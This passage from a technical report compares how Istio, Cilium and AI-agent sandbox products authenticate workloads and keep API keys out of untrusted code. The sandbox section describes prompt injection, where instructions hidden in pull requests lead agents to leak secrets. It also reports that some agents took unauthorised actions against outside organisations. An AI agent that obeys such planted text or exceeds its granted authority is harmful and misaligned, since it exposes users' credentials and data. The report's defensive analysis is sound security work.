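No private key is involved, so an attacker who takes over `orders` has no mesh key to copy. According to Cilium's *Threat Model*, a compromised pod without special privileges also can't impersonate another pod, because Cilium restricts the pod's source addresses and the tunnelled packets it can send. Cilium 1.20 lets an operator turn off the source address check for a single pod, such as one that runs a VPN, by annotating both the pod and its namespace. Untrusted tenants should not be able to edit either annotation.

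The protection is much weaker against an attacker who controls a whole node. The release 1.16 version of the same threat model warns that this attacker can make traffic appear to come from pods with any identity. Node-2 accepts the identity number in the packet header without proof that node-1 runs a pod with that identity. In Istio, the certificate authority's node check would limit the attacker to the identities of pods on the captured node.

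### Handshakes between Cilium agents

Cilium's original mutual authentication feature, in beta since release 1.14, added certificates to this system. Isovalent, the company behind much of Cilium's development, had argued for separating two jobs that TLS combines: verifying the identity at each end and protecting the data. If an operator writes a rule that requires authentication between `orders` and `payments`, the first connection proceeds as follows:

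1. An eBPF program matches the packet to the rule. It searches a table of completed handshakes and finds no entry for these two identities and the node involved.
2. It drops the packet and notifies the Cilium agent on its node.
3. The agents on the two nodes obtain the certificates and private keys for `orders` and `payments` from SPIRE. Cilium's *Mutual Authentication (Beta)* explains that the agents have a common SPIFFE identity of their own, which lets them request identities on behalf of other workloads.
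4. The agents perform a mutual TLS handshake with each other, one using the `orders` key and the other the `payments` key. In Isovalent's design, each agent also checks that the other node is supposed to run the workload named in the certificate.
5. If the handshake succeeds, the agent adds an entry to the table. The entry contains the two identities, the node and an expiry time, which is when the first of the certificates expires.
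6. `orders` sends the packet again, as TCP does automatically when a packet is lost. The eBPF program now finds the entry and lets the packet through.

The private keys stay with the Cilium agents, outside the application pods, much as they stay with ztunnel in ambient mode. But the agents use them only for the handshake. The application's data travels separately, and Cilium encrypts it only if the operator has turned on WireGuard or IPsec, two protocols that encrypt traffic between machines. WireGuard's encryption keys belong to the nodes. With IPsec, according to the threat model for release 1.16, all the nodes share one key. The feature's roadmap still listed encrypting the data with the secret from the agents' handshake as unfinished.

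An ordinary TLS session gets its keys from the handshake, so any data that `payments` can decrypt came from the party that proved its identity. In Cilium's design, the handshake only adds an entry to a table, and later packets pass if their identity numbers match that entry. If a packet has the wrong identity number, it could therefore be accepted as coming from a workload that didn't send it.

The separation works for UDP and other protocols that mutual TLS doesn't normally cover. Two identities need only one handshake for each node involved, however many connections their pods open, and the agents can renew certificates without interrupting any connections.

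Isovalent argued that the design also makes a stolen key less useful. A thief who copies the `orders` key still has to send traffic from a node that is supposed to run `orders`, with an identity number that `payments` accepts. In ambient mode, a key copied from ztunnel works from any machine that can reach the destination.

### An address that changes owner

In July 2022, before Cilium had mutual authentication, *Could network cache-based identity be mistaken?* (Sun and Kohavi, 2022) showed that a node's map could return the wrong identity. Sun and Kohavi worked at Solo.io, which sells an Istio-based alternative to Cilium, but they published their commands, so anyone could repeat the test. They installed Cilium 1.12 on a small test cluster with two versions of a client, `sleep-v1` and `sleep-v2`, and two versions of a server. Their rules allowed each client to call only the server with the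 same version number.

They then blocked the connection between the Kubernetes API server and the node that ran the first server. The Cilium agent there kept running but stopped receiving news about pods. Next they deleted all 15 `sleep-v1` pods and repeatedly restarted the `sleep-v2` pods until one received an address that a deleted pod had used:

| Moment | Pod with address 10.244.2.65 | Identity in the server node's map |
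|---|---|---|
| Before the outage | `sleep-v1` | 13174, which belongs to `sleep-v1` |
| After the old pods are deleted | None | 13174 |
| After the address is reused | `sleep-v2` | 13174 |

The `sleep-v2` pod then called the first server successfully, although the rules should have blocked it. WireGuard was on throughout the test and protected the traffic between the nodes, but it didn't prove which pod on the sending node had opened the connection.

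Sun and Kohavi cut the connection deliberately, but they note that a network outage, an overloaded API server or a Cilium agent upgrade could also leave the map out of date. They call this a limitation of identity based on network addresses rather than a bug in Cilium. A hostile program confined to one pod couldn't carry out the attack alone, because it would need to disconnect another node from the API server and replace pods. It could still benefit by accident if its pod received a recycled address during an outage.

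Delays in updating the map can also leave data unencrypted. With WireGuard or IPsec, a node encrypts a packet only if its map lists the destination as a pod on another node. If a new `payments` pod isn't in the map yet, the node treats its address as outside the cluster. According to Cilium's *Transparent Encryption*, the first packets may then leave unencrypted if the sender is allowed to contact outside addresses. An operator can prevent this by restricting the sender's access to those addresses or by enabling strict mode, which protects only IPv4 traffic.

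### The maintainers' redesign

The mutual authentication feature inherited the problem, because its table of handshakes also relied on identity numbers. In *Improving the security of Cilium's Mutual Authentication*, Cilium's maintainers acknowledged that the implementation was vulnerable "in certain modes and under certain circumstances", and thanked Solo.io's engineers for their persistence. For a rule that `payments` applies to incoming traffic, an attack required all of these conditions:

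- The cluster used native routing, so packets didn't include an identity number.
- The `payments` node had lost contact with the API server, while the `orders` node was still connected.
- The Cilium agents had already completed a handshake for `orders` and `payments`.
- The attacker could start a new pod on the `orders` node that received the address of a deleted `orders` pod.

The new pod could then send traffic as `orders` until the `payments` node reconnected or a certificate expired, which took at most 30 minutes by default. A cluster that used only network policies, like the one in the Solo.io test, had no such time limit.

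The maintainers' main remedy was to include the identity number in every packet. When a packet carries the number in its header, Cilium's eBPF programs use it and ignore the map. VXLAN traffic already carried it, and release 1.15 added a VXLAN header to WireGuard traffic. With the number in the packet, an out-of-date map on the `payments` node doesn't affect that node's rules for incoming traffic. Rules for outgoing traffic still depend on the map on the sender's node, so the maintainers advised operators not to rely on outgoing rules alone. They also preferred WireGuard to plain VXLAN, which doesn't stop an attacker on the network from altering packets.

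The maintainers also planned to require a handshake for every connection. *CFP-28986* (Young and Eyskens, 2024) proposed this mode for release 1.16. The kernel programs already kept a table of open connections, each identified by its protocol and the address and port at each end. Two new markers in each entry would record whether the connection needed authentication and whether the agents had completed it. An attacker who acquired an old address would then also have to take over an existing connection.

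The redesign fixed most cases of mistaken identity, but it didn't bind the application's data to the handshake. In 2026, Cilium's documentation still listed per-connection handshakes and a penetration test of the feature's security model as unfinished.

### Ztunnel in Cilium 1.20

Cilium's developers have since chosen a different design. They added ztunnel as a beta feature in release 1.19 in early 2026, and InfoQ (2026) interpreted the addition as a response to earlier criticism. On 30 July, Vibert and Chaiehloudj (2026) announced in *Cilium 1.20* that the maintainers had deprecated the original mutual authentication feature and would remove it in a later release. The notes for the first pre-release of Cilium 1.21 don't list its removal.

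Ztunnel is still in beta in release 1.20, and the feature it replaces was deprecated while still in beta. An operator who wants workload certificates from Cilium itself must therefore choose between these two features.

Vibert and Chaiehloudj give two practical reasons for the change. The old feature could drop the first packet of a connection, and the encryption it relied on didn't cover traffic between pods on the same node. Ztunnel holds a new connection until the handshake finishes, and it encrypts traffic within a node. It also avoids the mistaken identity in the Solo.io test, because the TLS session that proves the sender's identity also carries the data, inside an HBONE tunnel.

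In Cilium, an operator adds pods to this system one namespace at a time by applying a label. The Cilium agent puts redirection rules in each pod's network namespace, much as Istio's node agent does. The Cilium agent also replaces istiod as the source of ztunnel's configuration and, by default, its certificates.

This default appears to weaken one of ambient mode's protections. Cilium's *Ztunnel Transparent Encryption (Beta)* tells operators to create a private key for the certificate authority and store it in a Kubernetes secret. Cilium uses this key to sign workload certificates when ztunnel requests them. The setup commands create a certificate for Cilium's certificate server under the name `localhost`, which suggests that the server runs on every node and has access to the authority's key.

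If so, an attacker who takes over any node could copy that key and sign a certificate for any identity in the mesh. Istio's node check is meant to prevent this. The sample commands make the authority's certificate valid for ten years, so the stolen key could remain useful until the operator replaced it.

Release 1.20 also lets operators use SPIRE as the certificate authority, which keeps the signing key on the SPIRE server. Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service, AKS, takes this approach in a preview, which *Announcing public preview* (Aggarwal, 2026) describes as a joint project with Isovalent. According to Microsoft, SPIRE issues certificates for identities based on Kubernetes attributes such as namespace and service account, and ztunnel uses those certificates to encrypt traffic. Microsoft advises against using its AKS previews in production.

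Cilium also loses some of its earlier advantages by adopting ztunnel. Ztunnel encrypts only TCP, whereas the original feature could also authenticate UDP. Pods that use ztunnel can't communicate with pods that don't, so an operator has to check which services in a busy cluster call each other before moving them one by one.

Cilium's own port rules stop working too. Like network policies in ambient mode, they can act only on the encrypted connection to port 15008.

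### A shared Envoy for HTTP rules

Cilium's eBPF programs handle addresses, ports and identities, but they pass a connection to Envoy when a rule concerns the HTTP request inside it. Cilium normally runs one Envoy per node. If an operator allows `orders` to create charges but not issue refunds, the kernel diverts its connections to the node's Envoy, which parses each request and applies the rule. Traffic without HTTP rules can bypass Envoy.

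The two meshes also give Envoy different evidence about the caller. In Istio, the proxy takes the caller's name from a certificate. Cilium adds its own filter to Envoy, which applies rules to the identity number that Cilium assigned to the connection. HTTP rules therefore depend on the same identity numbers as layer 4 rules. For requests from outside the cluster, Cilium applies incoming rules to the original source address, according to its troubleshooting guide.

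In Cilium, a pod's node determines which Envoy handles its traffic. If two customers' pods share a node and both need HTTP rules, one Envoy process parses requests for both. In ambient mode, an operator can give each customer a separate waypoint even if their pods share a node. A Cilium operator would have to put the customers on separate nodes to get the same separation, so the concerns about mixing tenants in a layer 7 proxy apply more directly to Cilium's default layout.

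Combining Cilium's ztunnel with these HTTP rules also looks difficult. If ztunnel encrypts a request before it leaves the sender's pod and decrypts it only inside the receiver's network namespace, the Envoy between them can't read it.

| Design | Holder of the workload's private key | What ties a packet to an identity | What the pods share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istio ambient mode | Ztunnel on the pod's node | A TLS session opened with the workload's key | One ztunnel per node, plus any waypoints the operator assigns |
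| Cilium network policy alone | No key | The number in the packet header, or the node's address map | The kernel's eBPF programs, with no proxy at layer 4 |
| Cilium's original mutual authentication (deprecated) | Cilium agent | The same number, checked against a table of completed handshakes | One Cilium agent per node, which doesn't carry the data |
| Cilium with ztunnel (beta) | Ztunnel on the pod's node | A TLS session opened with the workload's key | One ztunnel per node |
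| Cilium's HTTP rules | No key needed to identify the caller | The identity number that Cilium gives to Envoy | One Envoy per node |

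## Can a waypoint keep API keys for outside services away from the pod?

Ambient mode moves the mesh key out of the pod but leaves the application's API keys inside it. Ztunnel can't supply those keys for the application, because it forwards HTTP requests unchanged and so can't add an authorization header. The sample ztunnel log in a Solo.io guide, *L7 waypoint egress*, includes an HTTP method and path, so the company's version of ztunnel can apparently read unencrypted requests. The guide doesn't describe a way for it to change them.

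Adding an API key to a request outside the pod requires a layer 7 proxy, which in ambient mode means a waypoint. Operators usually put waypoints in front of services inside the mesh, but they can also assign one to an outside host by registering the host in a ServiceEntry and labelling the ServiceEntry with the waypoint's name.

### One call to a model provider

Suppose the shop adds a `support` service that uses an OpenAI language model to draft replies to customers, and the operator wants to keep the shop's OpenAI key out of the `support` pod. Solo.io describes how to do this in a guide, *AI backends*, and in a blog post, *From Service Mesh to Agentic Mesh*. Both use agentgateway, an open-source proxy built for AI traffic, as the waypoint.

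The operator first stores the key in a Kubernetes Secret, an object for passwords and similar data. A second object, the backend, names the provider and the Secret. The operator also registers a made-up hostname, `myllm.example.com`, and assigns it to the waypoint. A call then goes like this:

1. The `support` application sends an unencrypted HTTP request to `http://myllm.example.com/openai`. The request contains the customer's question but no key.
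2. The redirection rules in the pod deliver the connection to ztunnel, which finds that this hostname has a waypoint.
3. Ztunnel opens an HBONE tunnel to the waypoint and signs the handshake with the private key of `support`. The waypoint takes the caller's SPIFFE ID from the certificate.
4. The waypoint compares the service account in that ID with its policy. If the policy doesn't list the account, the waypoint returns HTTP status 403 and sends nothing to OpenAI.
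5. The path begins with `/openai`, so the waypoint selects the OpenAI backend and adds an `Authorization` header with the key from the Secret.
6. The waypoint opens a new TLS connection to OpenAI, sends the request and returns the answer to `support`.

Each part of the path has its own encryption and its own proof of the caller's identity:

| Part of the path | Encryption | Proof of the caller's identity |
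|---|---|---|
| Application to ztunnel | None, but the traffic stays in the pod's network namespace | The socket on which the connection arrives |
| Ztunnel to waypoint | Mutual TLS | The certificate of `support` |
| Waypoint to OpenAI | Ordinary TLS | The shop's API key |

OpenAI receives the same key no matter which program makes the call, so only the waypoint can distinguish `support` from the shop's other programs. According to the blog post, the waypoint can also limit how many model tokens, the units in which providers measure text, each service account uses per hour. The waypoint doesn't log individual requests by default, so an operator has to turn the logs on beforehand to see which account made a call.

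An attacker who takes over `support` can still send requests through the waypoint, just as the attacker in `reports` could still call `billing`. They can spend the shop's money up to any limit the operator has set. They can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, and their access ends when the operator deletes the pod.

The key stays secret even if a request bypasses the waypoint, because the request reaches OpenAI without a key and OpenAI rejects it. But the attacker could use their own key to send the shop's data to their own OpenAI account, so the operator still needs a network policy that blocks the pod's direct access to outside addresses.

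The key could also come back to the pod in a response. *L7 waypoint egress* demonstrates adding a header at the waypoint by sending requests to httpbin.org, a public testing site that returns the headers it receives. In the sample output, the pod receives the added header and its value, so an API key added this way would reach the pod too. A model provider has no reason to return the key, but an operator should check for debugging pages and error messages that might, and limit the key to the hosts and paths the application needs.

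### When the application encrypts the request itself

Most libraries for public APIs use HTTPS by default, so the waypoint receives only encrypted bytes. According to Cloudflare's *TLS decryption*, a gateway can't see the full URL, headers or body of an encrypted request. The waypoint can't add a header either, because TLS detects any change to the encrypted data.

A proxy can still restrict where a program connects. agentgateway's *Egress proxy* describes a mode in which the program names the host in an HTTP CONNECT request, and the proxy allows or refuses the connection. However, the program must supply its own API key. The proxy can add the key only if it can read the request, which is possible in two ways.

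#### Sending plain HTTP into the mesh

The application can leave the encryption to the mesh, as `support` does. Solo.io's blog post claims that none of its features need application changes, but its example calls a plain HTTP address at a new hostname. If a program's provider address is configurable, switching to the new address may take only one setting. The switch is harder for an AI agent that installs tools as it works, because many of those tools have HTTPS addresses built in.

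Once `support` sends plain HTTP, more programs can also read the data. An attacker who controls either the ztunnel on `support`'s node or the waypoint can read every customer's question and the model's answer.

Encrypting the last part of the path takes a separate setting, which Istio calls TLS origination. By default, the Envoy waypoint in *L7 waypoint egress* decrypts the tunnel and forwards the request to the outside host in plain text. The operator has to change the outgoing port to 443 and add a DestinationRule, an Istio object that here tells the waypoint to open a TLS connection. Istio's *Egress Gateways with TLS Origination* includes the same rule. An operator who adds the API key but forgets these changes would send the key across the internet unencrypted. Even if the provider refuses plain HTTP, the waypoint will already have sent the key.

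Losing the redirection rules could also expose the customer's question. If `support` used a provider's real hostname, a request that the mesh didn't capture would leave the cluster unencrypted, with the customer's text in it but not the key. The made-up hostname needs no address outside the mesh, so a pod whose traffic isn't captured should fail to resolve it and never send the request.

#### Intercepting HTTPS

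Alternatively, the proxy can impersonate the provider, so the application can keep its HTTPS address. Google Cloud's *TLS inspection overview* describes the method. The proxy answers the application's TLS handshake with a temporary certificate it has just generated, reads the request, and opens its own TLS connection to the real site.

The application accepts the temporary certificate only if it trusts the certificate authority that signed it. *Connecting Agents*, from the access-control vendor Permit.io, warns that an agent's connections through the proxy will fail without this trust. An operator must install the authority's certificate in every container image, sometimes in several places within an image, because some programming languages keep their own lists of trusted authorities. Programs that accept only one particular certificate for a site will still refuse to connect.

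Interception also creates a new secret, the private key of that certificate authority. Anyone who copies this key can impersonate almost any website to any program that trusts the authority, if they can also get between the program and the site.

### What the published guides set up

The guides to egress through a waypoint look alike, but several of them don't add an API key.

agentgateway's *Ambient Egress* covers the open-source proxy. It puts the waypoint in a namespace of its own and sends requests from a test pod through it to httpbin.org. The waypoint adds a response header to prove that it handled the traffic. TLS to the provider and credential injection, the usual name for adding a key in the proxy, appear only in a list of further steps for production. The guide includes a network policy that blocks other outgoing traffic, and marks it as optional.

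Istio can also manage an agentgateway waypoint itself, but Istio's *Use agentgateway* says this requires a setting that is off by default. The supported objects cover gateways, routes and pools of AI servers, and none is specifically for credentials. With an Envoy waypoint, an operator could use the method in *L7 waypoint egress* to write the key into the route as an ordinary header value, but anyone with permission to read the route could then read the key. This limit comes from the waypoint's configuration rather than from Envoy. Envoy Gateway is a separate project that also uses Envoy, and its *Credential Injection* documents a filter that adds passwords, tokens or API keys for a chosen route or backend.

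Solo.io publishes two guides for its commercial version of agentgateway. Both cover alpha features, which the company doesn't support for production. The setup in *AI backends* adds the key as described above. *Agengateway waypoint egress* is for applications that manage their own credentials, and its waypoint "does not inject credentials". An operator who follows the second guide controls which service accounts may call OpenAI, but the key stays in the pod.

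The second guide doesn't solve the HTTPS problem either. Its test pods call `https://api.openai.com`, and its policy allows only POST requests. The waypoint can't read the method unless it decrypts the request, and the guide has no step for that. If the waypoint did enforce the policy, the guide's final test would fail, because it passes only if a GET request from the authorised pod succeeds.

Solo.io's descriptions of TLS origination also appear to conflict. *Overview of egress gateways* lists it as unsupported for egress through an agentgateway waypoint, but in the blog post the waypoint opens a TLS connection to the provider. They may both be right if the AI backend object sets up its own encrypted connection and the overview covers only the simpler setup. An operator should confirm that the outgoing connection is encrypted before storing a real key.

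#### Kuadrant and Vault

Kuadrant, an open-source project that adds access rules to Kubernetes gateways, documents a different arrangement. It uses an ordinary Istio gateway instead of a waypoint, and keeps the API keys in HashiCorp's Vault, a server for storing secrets. The pod identifies itself with its Kubernetes service account token instead of a mesh certificate:

1. The pod sends plain HTTP to the gateway with its default service account token in the `Authorization` header.
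2. Kuadrant's authorization service asks Kubernetes to verify the token.
3. The service logs in to Vault with the same token and reads the API key stored under the pod's namespace and service account.
4. The gateway replaces the token with the API key and sends the request to OpenAI over TLS.

Each team can have its own key, and the same rules can limit each account's requests, for example to 100 a minute. But the pod needs the default token that an operator would otherwise remove from an untrusted program. The gateway also receives that token, so an attacker who controls the gateway could use it to contact the Kubernetes API server as the pod.

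Kuadrant claims that the workload never touches the API key. This is true of a program that follows the intended path, but the example doesn't stop a hostile program from getting the key. The pod has the token that Vault accepts, and the guide includes no network policy to block the pod from reaching Vault, so a hostile program could log in to Vault directly and read its own API key. It could also read other teams' keys, because the example lets every workload that logs in read everything under `secret/egress/`.

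A narrower permission would protect the other teams, but not the pod's own key. The operator can protect that key too by blocking the pods' network access to Vault. It would be more thorough to have the gateway log in with its own identity and give the pods' tokens no access to Vault.

| Setup | Proxy | How the proxy identifies the caller | Does it add an API key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L7 waypoint egress* | Envoy waypoint | Mesh certificate | Only as plain text in the route |
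| agentgateway's ambient guide | agentgateway waypoint | Mesh certificate | Not in the demonstration |
| *Agengateway waypoint egress* (alpha) | agentgateway waypoint | Mesh certificate | No |
| *AI backends* (alpha) | agentgateway waypoint | Mesh certificate | Yes, from a Kubernetes Secret |
| Kuadrant | Istio gateway | Service account token | Yes, from Vault |

### Who can read or use the stored keys

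Moving the keys to a waypoint collects them in one place. Suppose 20 teams each have their own key for a model provider. If the keys are in the applications, an attacker who takes over one application gets one key. If all the teams share a waypoint that holds the keys, the same attacker gets none, but an attacker who takes over the waypoint gets all 20. The waypoint also parses HTTP requests from every team, so it is exposed to the kinds of layer 7 flaws found in Envoy in 2026. Giving each team its own waypoint would keep the keys separate, but the operator would have to run 20 proxies instead of one.

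An attacker may be able to get the key without breaking into the waypoint, depending on where the operator stores the key. In *AI backends*, the Secret, the waypoint and the agent pods share one Kubernetes namespace. A pod can normally read a Secret only if someone has mounted it there or given the pod's account permission to read it. But anyone who can create pods in a namespace can mount any of its Secrets in a new pod, so an agent with permission to start helper pods could get the key. Keeping both the waypoint and the Secret in a separate namespace prevents this, as long as the agent has no permissions there.

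An attacker who takes over istiod may also get the API keys, because istiod typically has permission to read Secrets, according to Istio. In June 2021, Istio also disclosed a flaw, rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity, that made gateway credentials accessible from other namespaces.

A program that can't read the key may still be able to use it. In *AI backends*, the operator sets up the key and the route before restricting the callers. Until the restriction is in place, any pod that can reach the waypoint can apparently make calls at the shop's expense. The restriction also has to match service accounts exactly. In April, Istio (2026) fixed a bug that made its own access rules treat a dot in an account's name as part of a search pattern, so a rule could match an account with a different name.

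### Who can change where a request goes

Anyone who can change the routes may be able to divert a request, and possibly the key with it. On 21 March, Istio (2026) published a security bulletin about clusters where tenants share a mesh and can write their own routing rules. A VirtualService, Istio's older type of route definition, belongs to one namespace but can affect traffic from the whole mesh. A tenant with permission to write one could redirect other tenants' requests, including those meant for outside services, to their own program.

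Mutual TLS doesn't prevent this, because the changed route makes the attacker's program the legitimate destination for that hostname. The attacker can answer in place of the real service or drop the requests. Forwarding them to a protected service inside the mesh is harder, because that service would receive the attacker's identity instead of the original caller's.

An attacker who diverts a request from `support` before it reaches the waypoint gets the customer's question and can invent a reply, but doesn't get the API key, because the proxy hasn't added it yet. If they can change the request's destination after the proxy adds the key, they get the key too. *AI backends* reduces this risk by attaching the key to the backend object that names the provider, so a different route wouldn't send that key to another host. In Kuadrant's example, the rule that adds the key is attached to the route,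 so someone who could edit the route's destination could apparently have the gateway send the key to a server of their choice.

Istio's maintainers consider the behaviour described in the bulletin to be expected. They designed these objects before Kubernetes had permissions for individual namespaces, and changing the behaviour would break existing installations. In a related post, they say they don't claim that Istio strictly isolates tenants by namespace. They recommend that only platform operators write these objects, or that tenants use the newer Kubernetes Gateway API, which was designed for routes that cross namespaces. Red Hat already requires the Gateway API for egress routing in ambient mode.

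If tenants must keep the older permissions, Istio suggests two further controls. An operator can limit which namespaces' routing rules a proxy accepts, but this doesn't work in an ambient mesh without waypoints. An operator can also set an admission policy that makes Kubernetes reject objects with hostnames the tenant isn't allowed to use, and this works in ambient mode too.

*Ambient Egress* configures its waypoint through the Gateway API to accept routes from all namespaces, so any tenant who can create routes can attach one to it. An operator who keeps API keys in a shared waypoint should accept routes only from namespaces that the platform team controls.

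A 2026 case shows that excessive routing permissions can expose credentials. Kubeflow, a platform for machine learning on Kubernetes, let ordinary users edit Istio objects. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-47237 Detail* (2026), a user with an editing role in any one Kubeflow namespace could steal other users' authorization tokens and take over their accounts. These tokens were for Kubeflow accounts rather than outside services. Insinuator reports that Kubeflow fixed the problem by removing the Istio permissions.

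### Reducing the number of stored keys

Some outside services don't need a stored key. agentgateway's *Cloud provider credentials* describes how the proxy can use the identity that Amazon, Microsoft or Google gives to a program on its cloud. The proxy obtains short-lived tokens or signs each request, so the operator has no long-lived secret to store. An attacker who controls the proxy can still use its cloud identity and may be able to copy a token that is still valid, so the page's claim that this leaves "nothing to leak" is too strong. The method doesn't help with services that issue their own long-lived keys.

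*Agengateway waypoint egress* proposes forwarding a signed token containing the workload's identity to the outside service, which can verify it directly if it supports such tokens. The guide uses OpenAI's address as its example but doesn't show that OpenAI accepts them.

Kenneth Hartman's *CB4A* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force but not a standard, proposes a broker that checks an agent's identity and issues its credentials. Its preferred method is to give the agent a short-lived token tied to a private key that the agent holds, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, argues for the draft's alternative, in which a proxy adds the credential and the agent never receives it. The post promotes agentgateway, but its main objection to the token is practical, because the protection works only if the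 outside service checks on every request that the sender holds the private key. GitHub tokens and ordinary API keys have no such check.

Posta acknowledges that the proxy approach creates a "high-value target". Solo.io's product also stores tokens for individual users, so its database may contain the GitHub and Slack tokens of everyone in a company. Hartman's draft rates a compromise of the broker as critical and cites a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, an AI gateway that held keys for dozens of providers.

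In a second post, Posta (2026) proposes encrypting the stored tokens under a master key that never leaves a separate key management service. In the strictest version, a broker must approve each decryption, so an attacker who takes over the component that stores the tokens can't decrypt them all. This protects the stored copies, but the waypoint still needs the plain API key in its memory to write the header, so an attacker who controls the waypoint can read it.

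## How does this layout compare with sandboxes built for agents?

Few operators use a waypoint to add API keys, but several companies that sell sandboxes for AI agents have adopted much the same design. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run commands and edit files, and these companies keep the agent's API credentials in a proxy outside it. The products differ in how strongly they isolate the agent, where the proxy runs and how many agents share the proxy.

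### Why agent code counts as hostile

An ordinary service runs code that its developers wrote or chose, while a coding agent writes programs, runs them immediately, and installs packages that nobody on the team has examined. Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, compares a large fleet of agents to thousands of "untrusted developers" whose actions nobody can fully review in advance.

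Agents also read text from strangers, such as bug reports, web pages and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). A language model can't reliably distinguish text it should work on from instructions it should follow, so an attacker can hide instructions in that text (prompt injection). Red Hat (2026) cites research that Microsoft published in June 2026, in which instructions hidden in GitHub pull requests could make automated agents leak secrets. This attacker only needs to submit text, without the spreadsheet library bug that the attacker in `reports` needed.

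An agent may also exceed its authority without an outside attack. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their agents had taken unauthorised actions against outside organisations. An operator should therefore assume that an agent may run any code and try anything its environment allows, as Istio assumes of a compromised pod.

### Where agent products keep the credential

#### A proxy on the same machine

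Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes sandboxes that run in virtual machines, each a simulated computer with its own operating system kernel. When an agent contacts `github.com`, the platform sends the request to an outbound Worker, a short JavaScript program that the customer writes. The Worker adds the GitHub token and forwards the request. The Worker runs on the same physical machine as the sandbox but outside the virtual machine, so the agent can't read the token.

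To read HTTPS requests, Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps its private key in a process outside the sandbox. Someone who stole a key could impersonate websites to only that key's sandbox.

The platform also gives the Worker the identity of the sandbox that sent each request, so the Worker can choose a different token for each sandbox. As with ztunnel's sockets, the platform apparently identifies the sandbox by where the connection comes from. The sandbox doesn't present a password or certificate.

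The operator can change the rules while the sandbox runs. In an example from Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), an agent can contact GitHub and the npm registry while it installs its tools, then loses all HTTP access.

Hermes, a Nous Research agent unrelated to the proxy design of the same name, uses a weaker boundary. According to Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, the agent's commands run in a Docker container, and a single iron-proxy process on the host holds the real API keys. The container has only placeholder tokens, which iron-proxy replaces with the real keys when requests arrive. Existing programs need few changes because they find the placeholder in the environment variable where they expect a key.

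Environment variables also direct programs in the container to iron-proxy, and a program that ignores them can open its own connection. It still has no real key, but it can send files to hosts that aren't on iron-proxy's list of permitted hosts.

Alibaba's sandbox comes closest to ztunnel in where its proxy runs. In Alibaba Cloud's *Outbound request header transformation*, an egress proxy on each node adds credentials to outbound requests or replaces placeholders in them, decrypting HTTPS requests to do so.

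#### A proxy that controls the sandbox's network

LangChain's LangSmith platform runs each sandbox in what the company calls a microVM, a small virtual machine. Its Auth Proxy sits outside the sandbox on the path of all outgoing TCP traffic, so a program can't avoid it by ignoring an environment variable. LangChain drops all UDP traffic. LangChain doesn't document whether sandboxes share a proxy process.

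LangSmith can also supply credentials that iron-proxy can't. A program signs its requests to Amazon's cloud with a key but doesn't send the key, so there is no key in the request to replace. Iron-proxy leaves such keys in the container. LangSmith gives the program a dummy key, and the Auth Proxy signs the request again with the real one.

For tokens that differ between users, the Auth Proxy can get the headers from a service run by the customer. It sends the service the identity of the sandbox and, in most cases, of the user who created it. The service returns the headers to add, and the proxy caches them for a set time. If the service fails to respond, the proxy rejects the agent's request.

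A LangSmith sandbox keeps the key outside but can still contact any public hostname unless the customer or LangChain sets a limit. For organisations without an Enterprise plan, LangChain limits access to a list of common package registries, code hosts and model providers.

#### OpenShell's move out of the pod

NVIDIA OpenShell, a sandbox system that runs on Kubernetes among other platforms, has changed its layout in the same direction as Istio. In the arrangement in NVIDIA's *Kubernetes Sandbox Topology*, the supervisor, the program that enforces the rules, ran in the agent's own container. That container needed NET_ADMIN, SYS_ADMIN and other powerful capabilities. In NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the supervisor has its own pod and the agent's container has no capabilities at all. A request then travels as follows:

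1. The agent tries to open a TCP connection.
2. A small OpenShell program in the agent's pod intercepts the attempt and identifies which program made it. This component holds no API credentials.
3. It passes the request to the supervisor over an encrypted channel.
4. The supervisor compares the destination and the calling program with the operator's policy. If the policy allows it, the supervisor replaces a placeholder with the real credential.
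5. The supervisor opens the connection to the outside service and relays the traffic.

A network policy blocks any connection the agent's pod tries to open directly. If the supervisor disconnects, the OpenShell program in the pod freezes the agent until a supervisor takes over again or a deadline passes.

Ztunnel identifies the pod that opened a connection, whereas OpenShell identifies the program, so an operator can allow `git` to contact GitHub and refuse everything else. A hostile script could still start `git` and choose what it pushes.

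NVIDIA used to handle the model provider's key separately from other keys. NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* describes how the agent sent model requests to a special address, `inference.local`. A router removed any credentials the agent had supplied and added the real key. All sandboxes under one gateway, OpenShell's control plane, used the same model and key. For GitHub tokens and other keys, NVIDIA's *Providers* describes placeholders that the proxy replaced in headers and web addresses.

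NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level*, from June 2026, still describes these two paths. It says that the agent's environment contains no real model key, but is less specific about other keys, which the gateway "injects" into the sandbox when creating it. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* no longer makes this distinction. Model keys now use placeholders too, and each placeholder works only for the hosts, ports and paths that the operator has approved.

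OpenShell's rules about individual HTTP requests start in audit mode, in which the proxy logs a violation but forwards the request. An operator could write a rule to make GitHub read-only and not realize that it blocks nothing until they switch it to enforcement.

| Product | Boundary around the agent's code | Location of the credential holder | Who shares the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | Virtual machine | Outbound Worker on the same machine, outside the virtual machine | The sandboxes of one application, though each can have its own token |
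| LangSmith | Virtual machine | Auth Proxy outside the sandbox | Not documented |
| Hermes | Docker container | iron-proxy process on the host | All the Docker sandboxes on that host |
| OpenShell on Kubernetes | Container, or a virtual machine if the operator chooses one | Supervisor in its own pod | One sandbox, or several if the operator sets up a shared pool |

With OpenShell, an operator can keep a credential outside the agent's pod without putting it in a process shared by the whole node. Each sandbox has its own supervisor, so an attacker who takes over one supervisor gets only one agent's credentials. However, the cluster has to run a second pod for every agent.

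#### Keys that sign

All these proxies handle secrets that a program sends over HTTP. Git can also use SSH, in which the client proves its identity with a signature, so the proxy has no header to fill in. Docker's *Credentials* describes sandboxes that keep the SSH private key in a program on the host. Processes in the sandbox can request signatures from that program but can't copy the key.

Ambient mode protects a mesh key in a similar way. However, ztunnel signs only the handshakes it conducts itself, while a hostile program in a Docker sandbox can choose what data gets signed. If the user signs commits with the same key, the program could create a commit that appears to come from that user.

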